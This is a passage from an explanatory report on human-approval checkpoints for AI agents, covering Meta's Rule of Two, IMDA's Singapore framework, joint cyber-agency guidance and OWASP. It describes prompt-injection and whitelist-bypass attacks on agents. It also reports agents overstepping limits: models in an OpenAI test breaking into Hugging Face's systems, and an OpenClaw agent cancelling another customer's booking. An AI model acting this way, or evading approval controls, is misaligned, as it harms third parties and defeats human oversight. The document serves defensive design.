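- Without C, the agent can't send the information out. A developer could limit it to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

Human approval thus works by restricting C. The planted instructions may still mislead the agent, but it can't complete the theft until a person has seen the message. The person therefore needs to see the recipient and the text. A box that says only "Send email?" would technically comply with the rule but do little to prevent the attack.

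The agent booking the Lisbon trip has all three properties because it reads hotel pages written by strangers, handles a passport number, and makes bookings and payments. In a similar travel example, Meta has the user confirm actions such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. Meta would also stop the agent from opening web addresses it composed itself, because an agent can leak data by including it in an address.

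The order of events also matters. An agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens a company's internal systems. The session would involve all three kinds of risk, but the agent could no longer send anything out by the time it had access to private data. The reverse order would be unsafe, because the agent would already have private data in its memory when it read the attacker's text.

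Soon after publication, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (processing untrusted input) and C (changing state or communicating externally) as safe. An agent with no access to private data can still do harm if a stranger's text controls its actions, for example by making it post abuse. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

A larger limitation, which Meta acknowledges, is that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. A coding agent that reads only trusted material but can change a live database has only properties B and C, so the Rule of Two would let it run unsupervised even though it could delete the wrong table. Anthropic's agent deleted branches of code after misreading an instruction, with no attacker involved. The rule is therefore useful alongside a list of irreversible or high-stakes actions, but it is a poor substitute for that list.

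Most personal assistants will have all three properties, because people want them to read incoming mail, use their private information and act for them. For these assistants, the Rule of Two comes close to a general requirement for supervision, but developers still decide which actions a person must review.

### What software guarantees and training doesn't

Software enforces some of the confirmation rules in these products, while the model is only trained or told to follow others, but the user sees the same confirmation box in both cases.

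By default, software limits OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to reading files, editing within a chosen folder and running local commands inside that boundary. Anything else needs the user's approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The boundary doesn't depend on Codex's judgement, so Codex can't bypass it by failing to ask. Users can remove the boundary by switching to Full Access mode. Since April 2026, they have also been able to have an automated reviewer decide on approval requests in their place.

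| Rule | What applies it | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's default boundary | Software | An action outside the boundary waits | Harmful edits inside the folder; the user turns it off |
| Claude Code's ask rules | Software | A matching command waits | The same effect through a command that doesn't match |
| Operator's Watch Mode | Software | The agent pauses when the user leaves | The user is present but not paying attention |
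| Chrome's list of sensitive sites | Software | Chrome asks before visiting a listed site | A sensitive site is missing from the list |
| Operator's and ChatGPT agent's confirmations | Training and instructions | Nothing in a single case; a measured rate in tests | The model misjudges the action, or an attacker misleads it |
| Chrome's requests before purchases and messages | Judgement by AI models | Nothing in a single case | A consequential button looks routine |

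Even when software enforces a rule exactly as written, the rule may not do what the user intended. Anthropic's documentation warns that rules meant to restrict a command's details are fragile. For example, if a user allows downloads from only one website, small changes in how the command is written can keep the rule from matching it as intended.

A trained model, by contrast, can recognise that a button marked "Continue" will spend €400, even if nobody wrote a rule about that button. But a recall of 92% on a test is an average over past cases, and it gives little indication of how the model would perform against an attacker who keeps trying until the model misses an attempt.

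It is sensible to have software require confirmation for actions it can recognise, such as payments through a dedicated tool, and to rely on the model only for the rest. This is harder for browser agents than for coding agents, because nearly everything a browser agent does is a click. That may explain why OpenAI at first supplemented Operator's confirmations with Watch Mode and outright refusals. Giving a browser agent a separate payment tool would make its purchases easier for software to catch.

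### What binds the companies

Very little in these documents obliges a developer to keep its confirmation rules. OpenAI's system cards describe products at launch, and the company can change those products later without anyone's consent. The cards mention the OpenAI Usage Policies, which are binding on users and forbid them to bypass OpenAI's protective measures, but OpenAI remains free under those policies to remove the measures itself.

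The Model Spec is a published policy that OpenAI says includes some public commitments, such as not optimising answers for revenue. Its guidance on side effects describes how models should behave, which is weaker than a promise that they will. Anthropic's framework and constitution are also policies that the company wrote for itself and can rewrite. The Google security paper and Meta's Rule of Two are design advice. The Rule of Two is older than Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in 2026, and does not list actions that Muse must confirm.

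Contracts have more force when a company sells its model to other developers. Google's documentation for the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model (2025), which operates a browser on a developer's behalf, describes a safety check that can mark an action as requiring confirmation. The developer's software must then ask the end user before carrying it out. Google's terms of service forbid developers from bypassing this request, but they don't oblige Google to keep marking the same actions.

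## Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents

Agent products come with their developers' confirmation rules, but a company that connects an agent to its own customer database or payroll must still decide which actions there need approval. IMDA wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for such organisations, whether they build their agents or buy them.

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched version 1.0 of the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), Teo said it was not yet as detailed as the government wanted, but that some expectations were better than none. Version 1.5, dated 20 May, added substantial advice on approval. On 5 June, IMDA added a case study from the drug company MSD to that version but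 left the advice on approval unchanged.

The framework has four parts: limiting risks before deployment, making humans accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Most of the advice on approval is in section 2.2.2, under accountability. How much an organisation has to rely on approval depends on how risky its agent is to begin with.

### Rating an agent's risk

In both versions, risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. IMDA gives contrasting examples for each factor:

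| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of use | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions | Harm |
| Scope of actions | Can only read a database | Can also write to it | Harm |
| Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation | Harm |
| Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data | Harm |
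| External systems | Uses an internal knowledge base | Reads the open web or sends data to outside services | Both |
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step | Likelihood |
| Task complexity | Lists action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy | Likelihood |
| Outside provider | The organisation runs the agent itself | A vendor runs it and discloses little | Likelihood |
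| System complexity | One agent works through steps in order | Several agents decide together and hand over work | Likelihood |

The last two rows are new in version 1.5, which also says that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. An agent can delete an order from a database in a second, but the customer may still be entitled to the goods.

IMDA distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy in choosing among them. A coding agent that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval for each step, has a wide range of actions and little autonomy. An agent that can read any file without asking, but can't change any, has a narrower range and more autonomy. If the first agent's approver stops paying attention, it can do as much damage as an unsupervised agent with the same tools, whereas the second still can't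 change a file. This is a good reason to remove unnecessary tools before deciding which actions need approval, which is the order IMDA follows.

IMDA doesn't say how to weigh the factors, so two companies could rate the same agent differently. MSD made its own scale with five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may need an architecture review and testing. Before enabling the higher levels, MSD is also adding software that enforces its policies while agents run.

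A risk rating covers an agent's entire use case, but even a low-risk agent may occasionally take a dangerous action, so companies also need rules for individual actions.

### Four kinds of checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point at which the agent must wait for a person's approval. IMDA named four kinds in version 1.0 and kept them in version 1.5:

- High-stakes actions and decisions: editing sensitive data, making a final decision in a high-risk field such as healthcare or law, or doing something that may create legal liability.
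- Irreversible actions: permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Atypical behaviour: opening a database outside the agent's area of work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- User-defined limits: anything else a user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

These are examples of what a company's checkpoints "can include", so a company may leave some out or add others.

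Treating every payment as irreversible is so broad that, taken literally, an agent would need approval to pay a €2 parking fee. Elsewhere, IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a preset amount, so a company can evidently set a threshold, but the framework gives no suggested amount. Messages raise the same problem. A customer-service agent that answers thousands of people a day can't wait for someone to approve every reply, so the company has to decide which replies need approval.

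The checkpoint for atypical behaviour compares an action with what is normal for the agent. Suppose a delivery agent's median route is 12 km and it chooses one of 24 km. The longer route may mean that the agent has misread an address or that someone has tampered with its instructions, even though the choice isn't high-stakes and the driver can turn round. A person who checks the route might instead find that the agent is right because a bridge is closed.

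This kind of checkpoint can catch problems that nobody thought to list. But it needs a record of normal behaviour, which a new agent doesn't have, and it misses an agent that makes the same mistake every day. IMDA's other example, the database outside the agent's area of work, may not need an approver, because an access control could keep the agent out.

User-defined limits allow for some people being more cautious than others. IMDA describes them as going beyond the organisation's own limits, which suggests that users can add checkpoints but not remove them. In both versions, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see salary records can't authorise an agent to open them.

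### What the approver sees and does

Both versions advise companies to keep approval requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data. In version 1.5, IMDA adds that a request should make the risk clear and include useful information such as a confidence score. For the Lisbon trip, a request might read: "Pay the airline €540 for a flight on 3 March. The ticket is non-refundable. This leaves €360 of your budget."

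A confidence score may help an approver less than a plain warning like "non-refundable". An agent that has misread the date of the conference may report 96% confidence in the wrong flight, and a user who sees that score may not check the date. Version 1.5 warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, but it has no similar warning about confidence scores. A company should probably test whether the scores match actual error rates before showing them to approvers.

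For a simple action, such as opening a database, the approver only needs to approve or reject it. For something more complex, such as a plan with many steps, it may be more productive to let the approver edit the plan before the agent starts. Version 1.5 adds that a company can require a written justification before the approver accepts or rejects a high-risk action.

IMDA doesn't explain the purpose of the written justification, but it would prevent reviewers from clicking by reflex and leave a record for later audits. Requiring one for both approvals and rejections also makes sense, because if only one answer needed a justification, a tired reviewer could save effort by always giving the other. The requirement would probably work best if it were rare, because someone who has to write 30 justifications a day is likely to start pasting in the same sentence.

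### When nobody can approve

Version 1.5 recommends denying an action by default when the approval system fails, for example because the human supervisors are unreachable or the agent attempts a new kind of action for which the company has no approval policy.

If unanswered requests went through, approval would protect the company only while someone was available to answer, and an attacker could wait until night. The AI Agent Index found this weakness in ChatGPT agent. IMDA's rule for new kinds of action is also stricter than the "approval gate" in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, which sends unclassified actions to a person.

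Denying an action can also cause harm. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new system when its next step needs approval, stopping there could leave both systems incomplete. IMDA doesn't say how long an agent should wait before treating the approver as unreachable, or what it should do with unfinished work. A company could reduce the problem by naming a second approver and by requesting approval before the agent begins steps that are dangerous to interrupt.

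### Checking the approvers

In version 1.0, IMDA told companies to audit human oversight regularly but did not say how. Version 1.5 suggests two measurements. The override rate is how often people reject or modify the agent's actions, and a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The response time is how long people take to review an action, and a short time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

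The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the agent's requests were harmful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful reviewer who rejects those 20 has an override rate of 2%. A careless reviewer who rejects 20 requests at random has the same rate but stops an average of only 0.4 harmful requests. If the agent improves and makes only five harmful requests in 1,000, the careful reviewer's rate falls to 0.5%, which looks worse even though the reviewer still rejects every harmful request.

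A high override rate can also mislead. It may mean that reviewers are attentive, but it may also mean that the agent performs poorly, the requests are confusing or reviewers are rejecting good proposals.

Response times have similar problems. An experienced engineer may need only two seconds to approve a familiar command, especially if the request is as short and clear as IMDA recommends. Someone who opens a request, goes to lunch and approves it an hour later will appear to have reviewed it carefully. Times are more informative if the company compares similar requests, because two seconds is enough to review a calendar entry but not a 40-line change to a payment system.

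Reviewers who know that their employer is watching these two figures might also start waiting a few seconds before clicking, or reject a harmless request now and then. The employer could avoid this by planting some bad requests and counting how many the reviewers stop, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. This test would measure more directly whether approval catches errors, but IMDA doesn't include it among its suggested audits.

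Version 1.5 also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, since this may indicate compromised oversight. An unusual pattern is a reason to check a reviewer's decisions, but it doesn't prove them wrong. If most of a team has stopped reading the requests, the outlier may be the only person who still reads them.

Approvers need to be able to judge an action as well as pay attention to it. In both versions of the framework, IMDA recommends training people to recognise common failures, such as an agent that refers to an outdated policy. Version 1.5 adds that approvers need expertise in the subject, and gives the example of people who have an agent write software for them but lack the engineering knowledge to review it. X0PA, a recruitment software company, trains its users to expect that an agent may misinterpret an unusual career path. Its customers'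 recruiters and hiring managers make the shortlisting and final selection decisions.

This expertise may become harder to find. IMDA warns that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks that new staff usually learn from, and recommends giving employees enough training and practice to keep their basic skills. A company that doesn't do this could eventually have approvers who have never done the work they are checking.

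### Tencent's CodeBuddy

The most detailed example of approval rules in version 1.5 is CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's own engineers use. It can plan, write, test and deploy code. Tencent sets these defaults:

| Action | Default rule | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | No approval | Not applicable |
| Edit files | Approval | Until the session ends |
| Run a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
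| Make a network request | Approval | Not specified |
| Use an outside tool through the Model Context Protocol | Allow, ask or deny, depending on the rules | Not specified; a newly connected server also needs a trust check |

Tencent decides which actions need approval by the type of tool the agent uses, which is only a rough guide to risk. An agent can read a file of passwords without approval but needs approval to correct a typo, at least the first time in a session. The approval required for network requests offers some protection, because an agent that has read the passwords would still need permission to send them out through a network request.

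Approval lasts longer for shell commands than for edits, even though a shell command can delete a whole folder. This is probably because programmers run the same few commands many times a day and would soon tire of approving them. Claude Code's standard settings work the same way.

When a user permanently approves a type of command, a harmful command may run without review because it resembles an approved one. In Tencent's example, a developer whitelists a type of command for downloading documentation, so the agent, CodeBuddy, can run it without asking. Later, the agent proposes a command that begins the same way but adds a second instruction that writes an unexpected file to the computer. A filter that checked only the beginning would let it through. CodeBuddy monitors commands for such additions and can require fresh approval despite the whitelist. This protection depends on the monitoring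 catching the addition, but it is better than allowing every command that resembles an approved one.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the command backs up a database, and the explanation includes where the agent will save the compressed copy, that the computer will ask for a password, and that the original database will not change. It also describes the backup as a "read-only operation", which is a little too reassuring because the command creates a second copy of all the data, and the user should consider who can open it.

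Users and organisations can change the default permissions for each project. Tencent suggests that looser settings may suit a prototype with no access to live systems, while projects involving secret keys or live infrastructure need stricter ones. Users can therefore remove some checkpoints as well as add them, which goes further than IMDA's description of user-defined limits. The case study shows how a company can design approval, but it has no figures on how often CodeBuddy's users reject commands or how many harmful ones they catch, so readers cannot judge how well the design works.

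### Approving limits or inputs instead of actions

Some other companies in version 1.5 involve people without asking them to approve each action. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total for the bank transfer. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside those limits. This suits payroll because the total is predictable, but an error in one person's salary could still get through if the total stayed below the maximum.

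Employees at Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, check messages from outsiders before the company's public-facing agent reads them. They filter out prompt injections and questions designed to extract confidential information. In terms of Meta's Rule of Two, this limits the agent's exposure to untrustworthy input rather than its ability to act. The check takes a lot of work, and the company expects to drop it as the agent becomes more reliable.

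GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, reduced the burden on approvers by letting its programmers run coding agents in sandboxes. The sandbox limits the damage commands can do, so some can run without constant requests for approval.

### How the approval advice changed

The list of checkpoints hardly changed between January and May 2026. Nearly all the new material is about making approval effective once a company has decided where to require it.

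| | Version 1.0, January 2026 | Version 1.5, May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Four kinds | The same four |
| Approval request | Short and clear | Also makes the risk clear, for example with a confidence score |
| Approver's response | Approve, reject or edit | Also a written justification for high-risk actions |
| Audits of approvers | Regular, with no method given | Override rates, response times and unusual reviewers |
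| Approver's knowledge | Training on common failures | Also expertise in the subject |
| No approver or no policy | No rule | Deny by default |
| Enforcement | Sample technical controls | Prefer system-level controls to prompts, especially for higher-risk actions |
| Case studies | None | 14 in May, 15 in June |

Version 1.5 is more useful than version 1.0 for a company designing an approval system. A company that adopted version 1.0 in January could have followed all its advice on approval and still had an agent that acted without approval when nobody answered its request.

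### Legal status and uptake

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. If a company ignores the checkpoints and its agent pays the wrong supplier, the company is still responsible.

IMDA received feedback from more than 60 companies between versions 1.0 and 1.5. Its acknowledgements include Google, Microsoft, Mastercard, Tencent and the Singaporean bank DBS, as well as eight government agencies. The feedback is good evidence of interest in the framework, but the companies that commented haven't necessarily adopted it.

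The case studies are only slightly better evidence of adoption. GovTech introduced its first coding agents in October 2025, three months before version 1.0 came out, so it can't have been following the framework at the start. Several of the companies, including Dayos, X0PA and Workday, sell the kind of product they describe, so they have an interest in presenting it well. The case studies do show that IMDA's advice is close to what some companies already do.

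IMDA applied the framework in a May 2026 case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that its developers launched with few security controls. The case study drew on the experience of Microsoft and the ride-hailing company Grab, among others. It recommends testing human approval before deployment by having the agent attempt forbidden actions. Outside IMDA, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws on the framework in its discussion of human approval.

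When version 1.0 came out, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), promised guidelines for testing agents. IMDA released them on 14 October as a "starter kit". The kit has four steps, beginning with identifying risks and designing tests, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Testing matters for approval because a company needs to know whether its agent asks for approval when it should, as both versions of the framework point out.

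The government may go beyond voluntary advice. In October 2026, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian healthcare database, members of Singapore's parliament asked how well the country's systems would withstand such agents. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How replied that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Elysia Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). On 4 November, another minister, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

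## Joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies

On 1 May 2026, nineteen days before version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, six government agencies published security advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Their main concern is that an agent with access to an organisation's systems gives attackers a new way in and can do damage by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote the guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

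The guidance is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Each group of recommendations is marked as mainly for the developers who build agents, the vendors who sell them or the operators who run them. The guidance is voluntary and carries a disclaimer that it is not legal advice. CISA (2026) urged organisations to "read and implement" it but did not require them to.

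### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than its job requires, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- Design and configuration: the organisation sets the agent up badly, for example by checking its permissions only once, at start-up.
- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it, for instance through prompt injection.
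- Structural: a fault in one agent or tool spreads to others connected to it.
- Accountability: nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

The example of behaviour risk shows why approval matters. A company lets an agent write to any part of its devices' file systems so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. A firewall controls which network traffic gets through, and its logs can show investigators where an intruder went. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which its permissions allow even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

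### Resets, network egress and deleted records

Under the heading "Human in the loop", the six agencies recommend that a person approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out. They also recommend review or approval where an error would have serious consequences, and give system resets, network egress and deletion of critical records as examples. They don't explain why they chose these.

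A system reset restarts a computer or returns it to an earlier state. Restarting a laptop interrupts its owner for a minute, but restarting the server that holds a hospital's patient records interrupts everyone who is using them. Returning a firewall to its factory settings can remove the rules that keep intruders out. A reset can also erase the contents of a computer's memory, including evidence that investigators would need after an attack.

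Network egress is data leaving an organisation's network, whether in an email, a file upload or a request to a website. An intruder who has found confidential files still has to get them out, so this is often the last chance to prevent the theft. Taken literally, though, the example would require approval for every web search an agent makes, which is impractical. An organisation would probably have to permit some destinations in advance and require human approval only for unfamiliar ones or for sensitive data.

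Deleting critical records may be permanent, and backups help only if they are recent and the agent can't delete them too. The agencies are stricter about logs and audit records, saying the organisation should quarantine every deletion request until a person has reviewed and approved it. In the firewall example, this would have delayed the insider's request only if somebody else had reviewed it, and the agencies don't specify that the approver must be someone other than the requester.

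The three examples correspond roughly to high-stakes, external and irreversible actions. They don't include purchases, which were prominent in OpenAI's rules for Operator. But elsewhere the agencies describe an attacker using a procurement agent's excessive access to change contracts and approve payments, so they would presumably count a large payment as high-impact, although they give no amount.

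### Approval elsewhere in the guidance

Other parts of the document also call for a person's involvement:

- When designing an agent, developers should build in mandatory approval for "decision-making steps", along with ways to watch the agent, interrupt it and reverse its actions.
- Moderate-stakes actions should need the agreement of several agents. High-stakes actions should need that agreement and a person's approval.
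- An agent that is in an uncertain situation should stop by default and refer the matter to a human reviewer.
- Organisations should give priority to reviewing high-risk incidents, including those in which a person refused an action.
- Operators should regularly test whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval.

The first recommendation is vague, since an agent makes a decision at every step. The second relies on agents to check one another, which may add little protection if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes. The agencies describe a failure in which agents accept other agents' false outputs as true.

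Singapore advises measuring how often reviewers refuse an agent's actions, and examining those refusals is a useful addition. If a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a database, for example, someone should find out why the agent tried to delete it.

The agencies say little about how to handle approval requests. They don't describe what a request should show, how to prevent approval fatigue or what should happen if nobody answers. They do warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the UK agency said that an agent isn't ready if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

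### Who decides what needs approval

Under the guidance, system designers or operators should decide when an agent needs approval, and they should not delegate that decision to the agent. An agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

This advice fits poorly with products that rely on a model to recognise consequential actions, as Operator did. It could be read leniently to allow that approach, on the grounds that OpenAI made the decision when it wrote the rules and the model only applied them. On a stricter reading, software outside the model should apply the rules wherever it can.

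The agencies do leave some judgment to the agent, because they want it to stop when a situation is uncertain. The two recommendations are compatible if an agent can add approval requests but never remove any. The agencies' guidance does not mention a role for users in setting the rules, whereas Singapore's framework lets users add limits.

The agencies recommend assessing an action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which safeguards it needs. They set no thresholds, so an organisation could rank a very unlikely but disastrous action, such as wiping every server, above or below a common but minor one, depending on how it weighs the three factors.

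### Least privilege, staged deployment and reversibility

The joint guidance treats human approval as one of several overlapping controls. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, comes first in practice because it makes some dangerous actions impossible. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs. With that restriction, the update agent couldn't have deleted the firewall logs even if a careless reviewer had approved the request.

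For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend "just-in-time" credentials, which are passwords or digital keys that a system issues when an agent needs them rather than in advance. An organisation could withhold the credential until a person approves the action, so an agent that failed to ask would lack the access to go ahead. The agencies recommend both just-in-time credentials and human approval but don't connect them in this way.

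The agencies also warn about permissions that last too long. In one scenario, a customer-support agent relies on authorisation it received earlier, which lets an attacker who has compromised a connected scheduling tool reach account-management functions. They recommend that software check authorisation at each request. Standing approvals, such as those Claude Code and CodeBuddy keep for a whole project, carry a similar risk, but the guidance doesn't say how long a person's approval should remain valid.

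Staged deployment means starting an agent with little access and autonomy, then expanding both if evaluations go well. After a failure, the operator should reduce them again. Organisations can use this approach to relax approval requirements gradually, but the agencies don't say what evidence would justify dropping one. For example, fifty correct database changes might reassure an operator about the next routine change but reveal little about how the agent would respond to a malicious instruction.

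Reversibility helps to classify an action beforehand and to repair any damage afterwards. The agencies want ways to restore a system to a known good state, and they prioritise reversibility over efficiency until security practices mature. But restoring a system can't bring back data that has already left the network, so outbound data transfers still need a check in advance.

### Low-risk tasks and high-impact actions

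In the introduction, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Later, they explain how people should approve high-impact actions. Organisations that fully followed the first advice might seem to have little use for the second. Cybersecurity Dive reported both when the guidance came out, without reconciling them.

One explanation is that a low-risk task can lead to a high-impact action. For example, an agent installing a routine update might delete firewall logs along the way. The agencies come close to this explanation when they recommend controls to stop agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier activities on their own. An agent would then need approval to go beyond its permitted task.

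Another explanation is that the restriction is temporary. The conclusion recommends *beginning* with low-risk tasks, and the advice on staged deployment assumes that access and autonomy will grow. The introduction, however, sets no time limit on the restriction.

Neither explanation settles whether an agent's regular job can be high-risk. For example, a company might want an agent to prepare supplier payments, with an employee approving each one. The introduction suggests that the company shouldn't use an agent for this at all, while the section on human approval suggests that it can.

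Later statements also left it unclear whether the restriction to low-risk tasks is temporary. In July, ASD advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding, which supports the idea that it is. But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), issued the same month and modified in September, keeps the instruction to use agents only for low-risk tasks. For now, the cautious reading is that human approval doesn't make a high-risk task suitable for an agent.

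### Australia's notices of July and August 2026

On 24 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about a test at OpenAI. The company had tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark of hacking ability. To get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in other software, connected to the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

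ASD responded by repeating much of the joint guidance, including human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". It also asked organisations to set clear approval points for riskier activities. The incident shows that approval steps are limited by the security of the software that enforces them. A rule requiring approval for network egress would have covered the models' connection to the internet, but the models got out by exploiting a software flaw.

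The second notice, on 11 August, concerned a case ABC News had reported the day before. A man it called Andrew had asked an assistant built with OpenClaw to book gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* gives the details. The agent got around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent tried removing the person at the top of the list, and succeeded because the gym's software didn't check whether a user was entitled to cancel someone else's place. Andrew moved from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to put the other customer back, it couldn't.

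Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many people online doubted the story. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers would usually refuse to behave this way. ASD cited the ABC's report and described no investigation of its own, so the case is better evidence of what concerns the agency than of how often agents do such things.

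The Australian Signals Directorate's notice told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where these may involve third-party services or other users. This comes closer to treating an action's external reach as enough reason to require approval. The recommendation is very broad, since most tasks that people give a personal agent involve a third-party website.

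Almost anyone would consider booking a gym class a low-risk task, so limiting the agent to low-risk tasks wouldn't have protected the other customer. Requiring Andrew's approval might have, depending on how the request was worded. He would probably have agreed to "Move you up the waiting list?", because he had just asked for that. He would have known what the agent was about to do if the request had been "Cancel another customer's place?"

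The UK agency followed on 20 August with interim advice that included human oversight, isolated environments and tightly controlled access. It was still preparing formal guidance to replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

### Use in government policy and procurement

The clearest sign of similar advice entering government policy is in Australia's *Information Security Manual*, a catalogue of security measures maintained by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). Centraleyes' *Australian Information Security Manual* reports that a measure added in June 2026 recommended that AI applications flag risky actions, as defined by each organisation, for human approval. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) describes a firmer version, under which applications should require approval before any "sensitive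 or high-impact" action. That is nearly the wording of the July notice, though the list of changes doesn't cite the joint guidance.

Two additions in September would help in cases already described:

- An agent's tools should have only the permissions that both the user and the agent's specific task allow. The insider outside the IT group could not then have used the update agent to delete logs.
- Content that an agent retrieves from outside should not be able to override human approval requirements. This addresses attacks like the email that told Claude no further confirmation was necessary.

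The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) states that organisations are not legally required to follow it unless legislation or a lawful direction compels them. Government bodies have more reason to follow it, because a Department of Home Affairs security advisory told them to implement its recommendations, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

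On 4 June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on technology, published a separate standard for government agencies, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The addendum is best-practice guidance that agencies are "expected to apply". Agencies "must" have human oversight, including ways for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. A supervisor who can stop an agent partway through might satisfy this requirement, so it does not require approval beforehand. Approval for high-impact tools appears in a different section, on design, among the things agencies "should" do. Neither section mentions the joint guidance, and the resemblance may reflect ideas that were already common.

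The evidence on procurement is weaker, because the six agencies suggest that vendors and operators consult their design advice when sourcing agents but don't propose contract terms. Under Australia's manual, when a commercial provider supplies a service, the customer's chief information security officer decides whether to accept the security risks, and can restrict what the system does or refuse to authorise it. A government buyer could therefore reject an agent that makes high-impact changes without approval, but that would be the buyer's decision.

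## Technical standards and protocols that call for approval

Engineers who build agents also work from security checklists and protocol specifications, which cover approval for individual tools. OWASP, an open community for software security, publishes lists of the main risks in AI applications. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the format many agents and tools use to exchange requests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on security controls for agents but is less far along.

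### Excessive agency in OWASP's list

OWASP ranks the ten most serious security risks of applications built on large language models. One is excessive agency, which OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines as a weakness that lets an application take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition covers honest errors as well as attacks. OWASP gives three causes:

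- Excessive functionality: a tool can do more than the job needs. A developer wants an agent to read documents, but the tool can also change and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a tool that only needs to read a database logs in with an account that can also alter it.
- Excessive autonomy: the application takes high-impact actions without a check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking.

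As a remedy for the third cause, OWASP's 2025 edition recommends that a person approve "high-impact actions" beforehand, but it doesn't define the term. Its examples are deleting documents, posting on social media and sending email; none of them is a payment. OWASP seems to mean the term broadly, since most emails do little harm even when they are wrong.

For an application that writes social media posts, OWASP recommends putting the human approval step inside the tool's "post" function. The agent then can't skip this step, as it could if the rule were only in its prompt. OWASP also recommends that the system receiving a request check it against a security policy, so that the model never decides whether its own action is allowed.

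OWASP's main example is an email attack like the one Meta describes, but in OWASP's version the assistant only needs to summarise incoming mail, and its tool can also send messages. The developer could use a tool that only reads mail, log in with read-only access, or make the user review each draft and press "send". If the user only wants summaries, the first two remedies remove nothing the user needs and require no approvals. Approval is worthwhile when the user wants the assistant to write emails.

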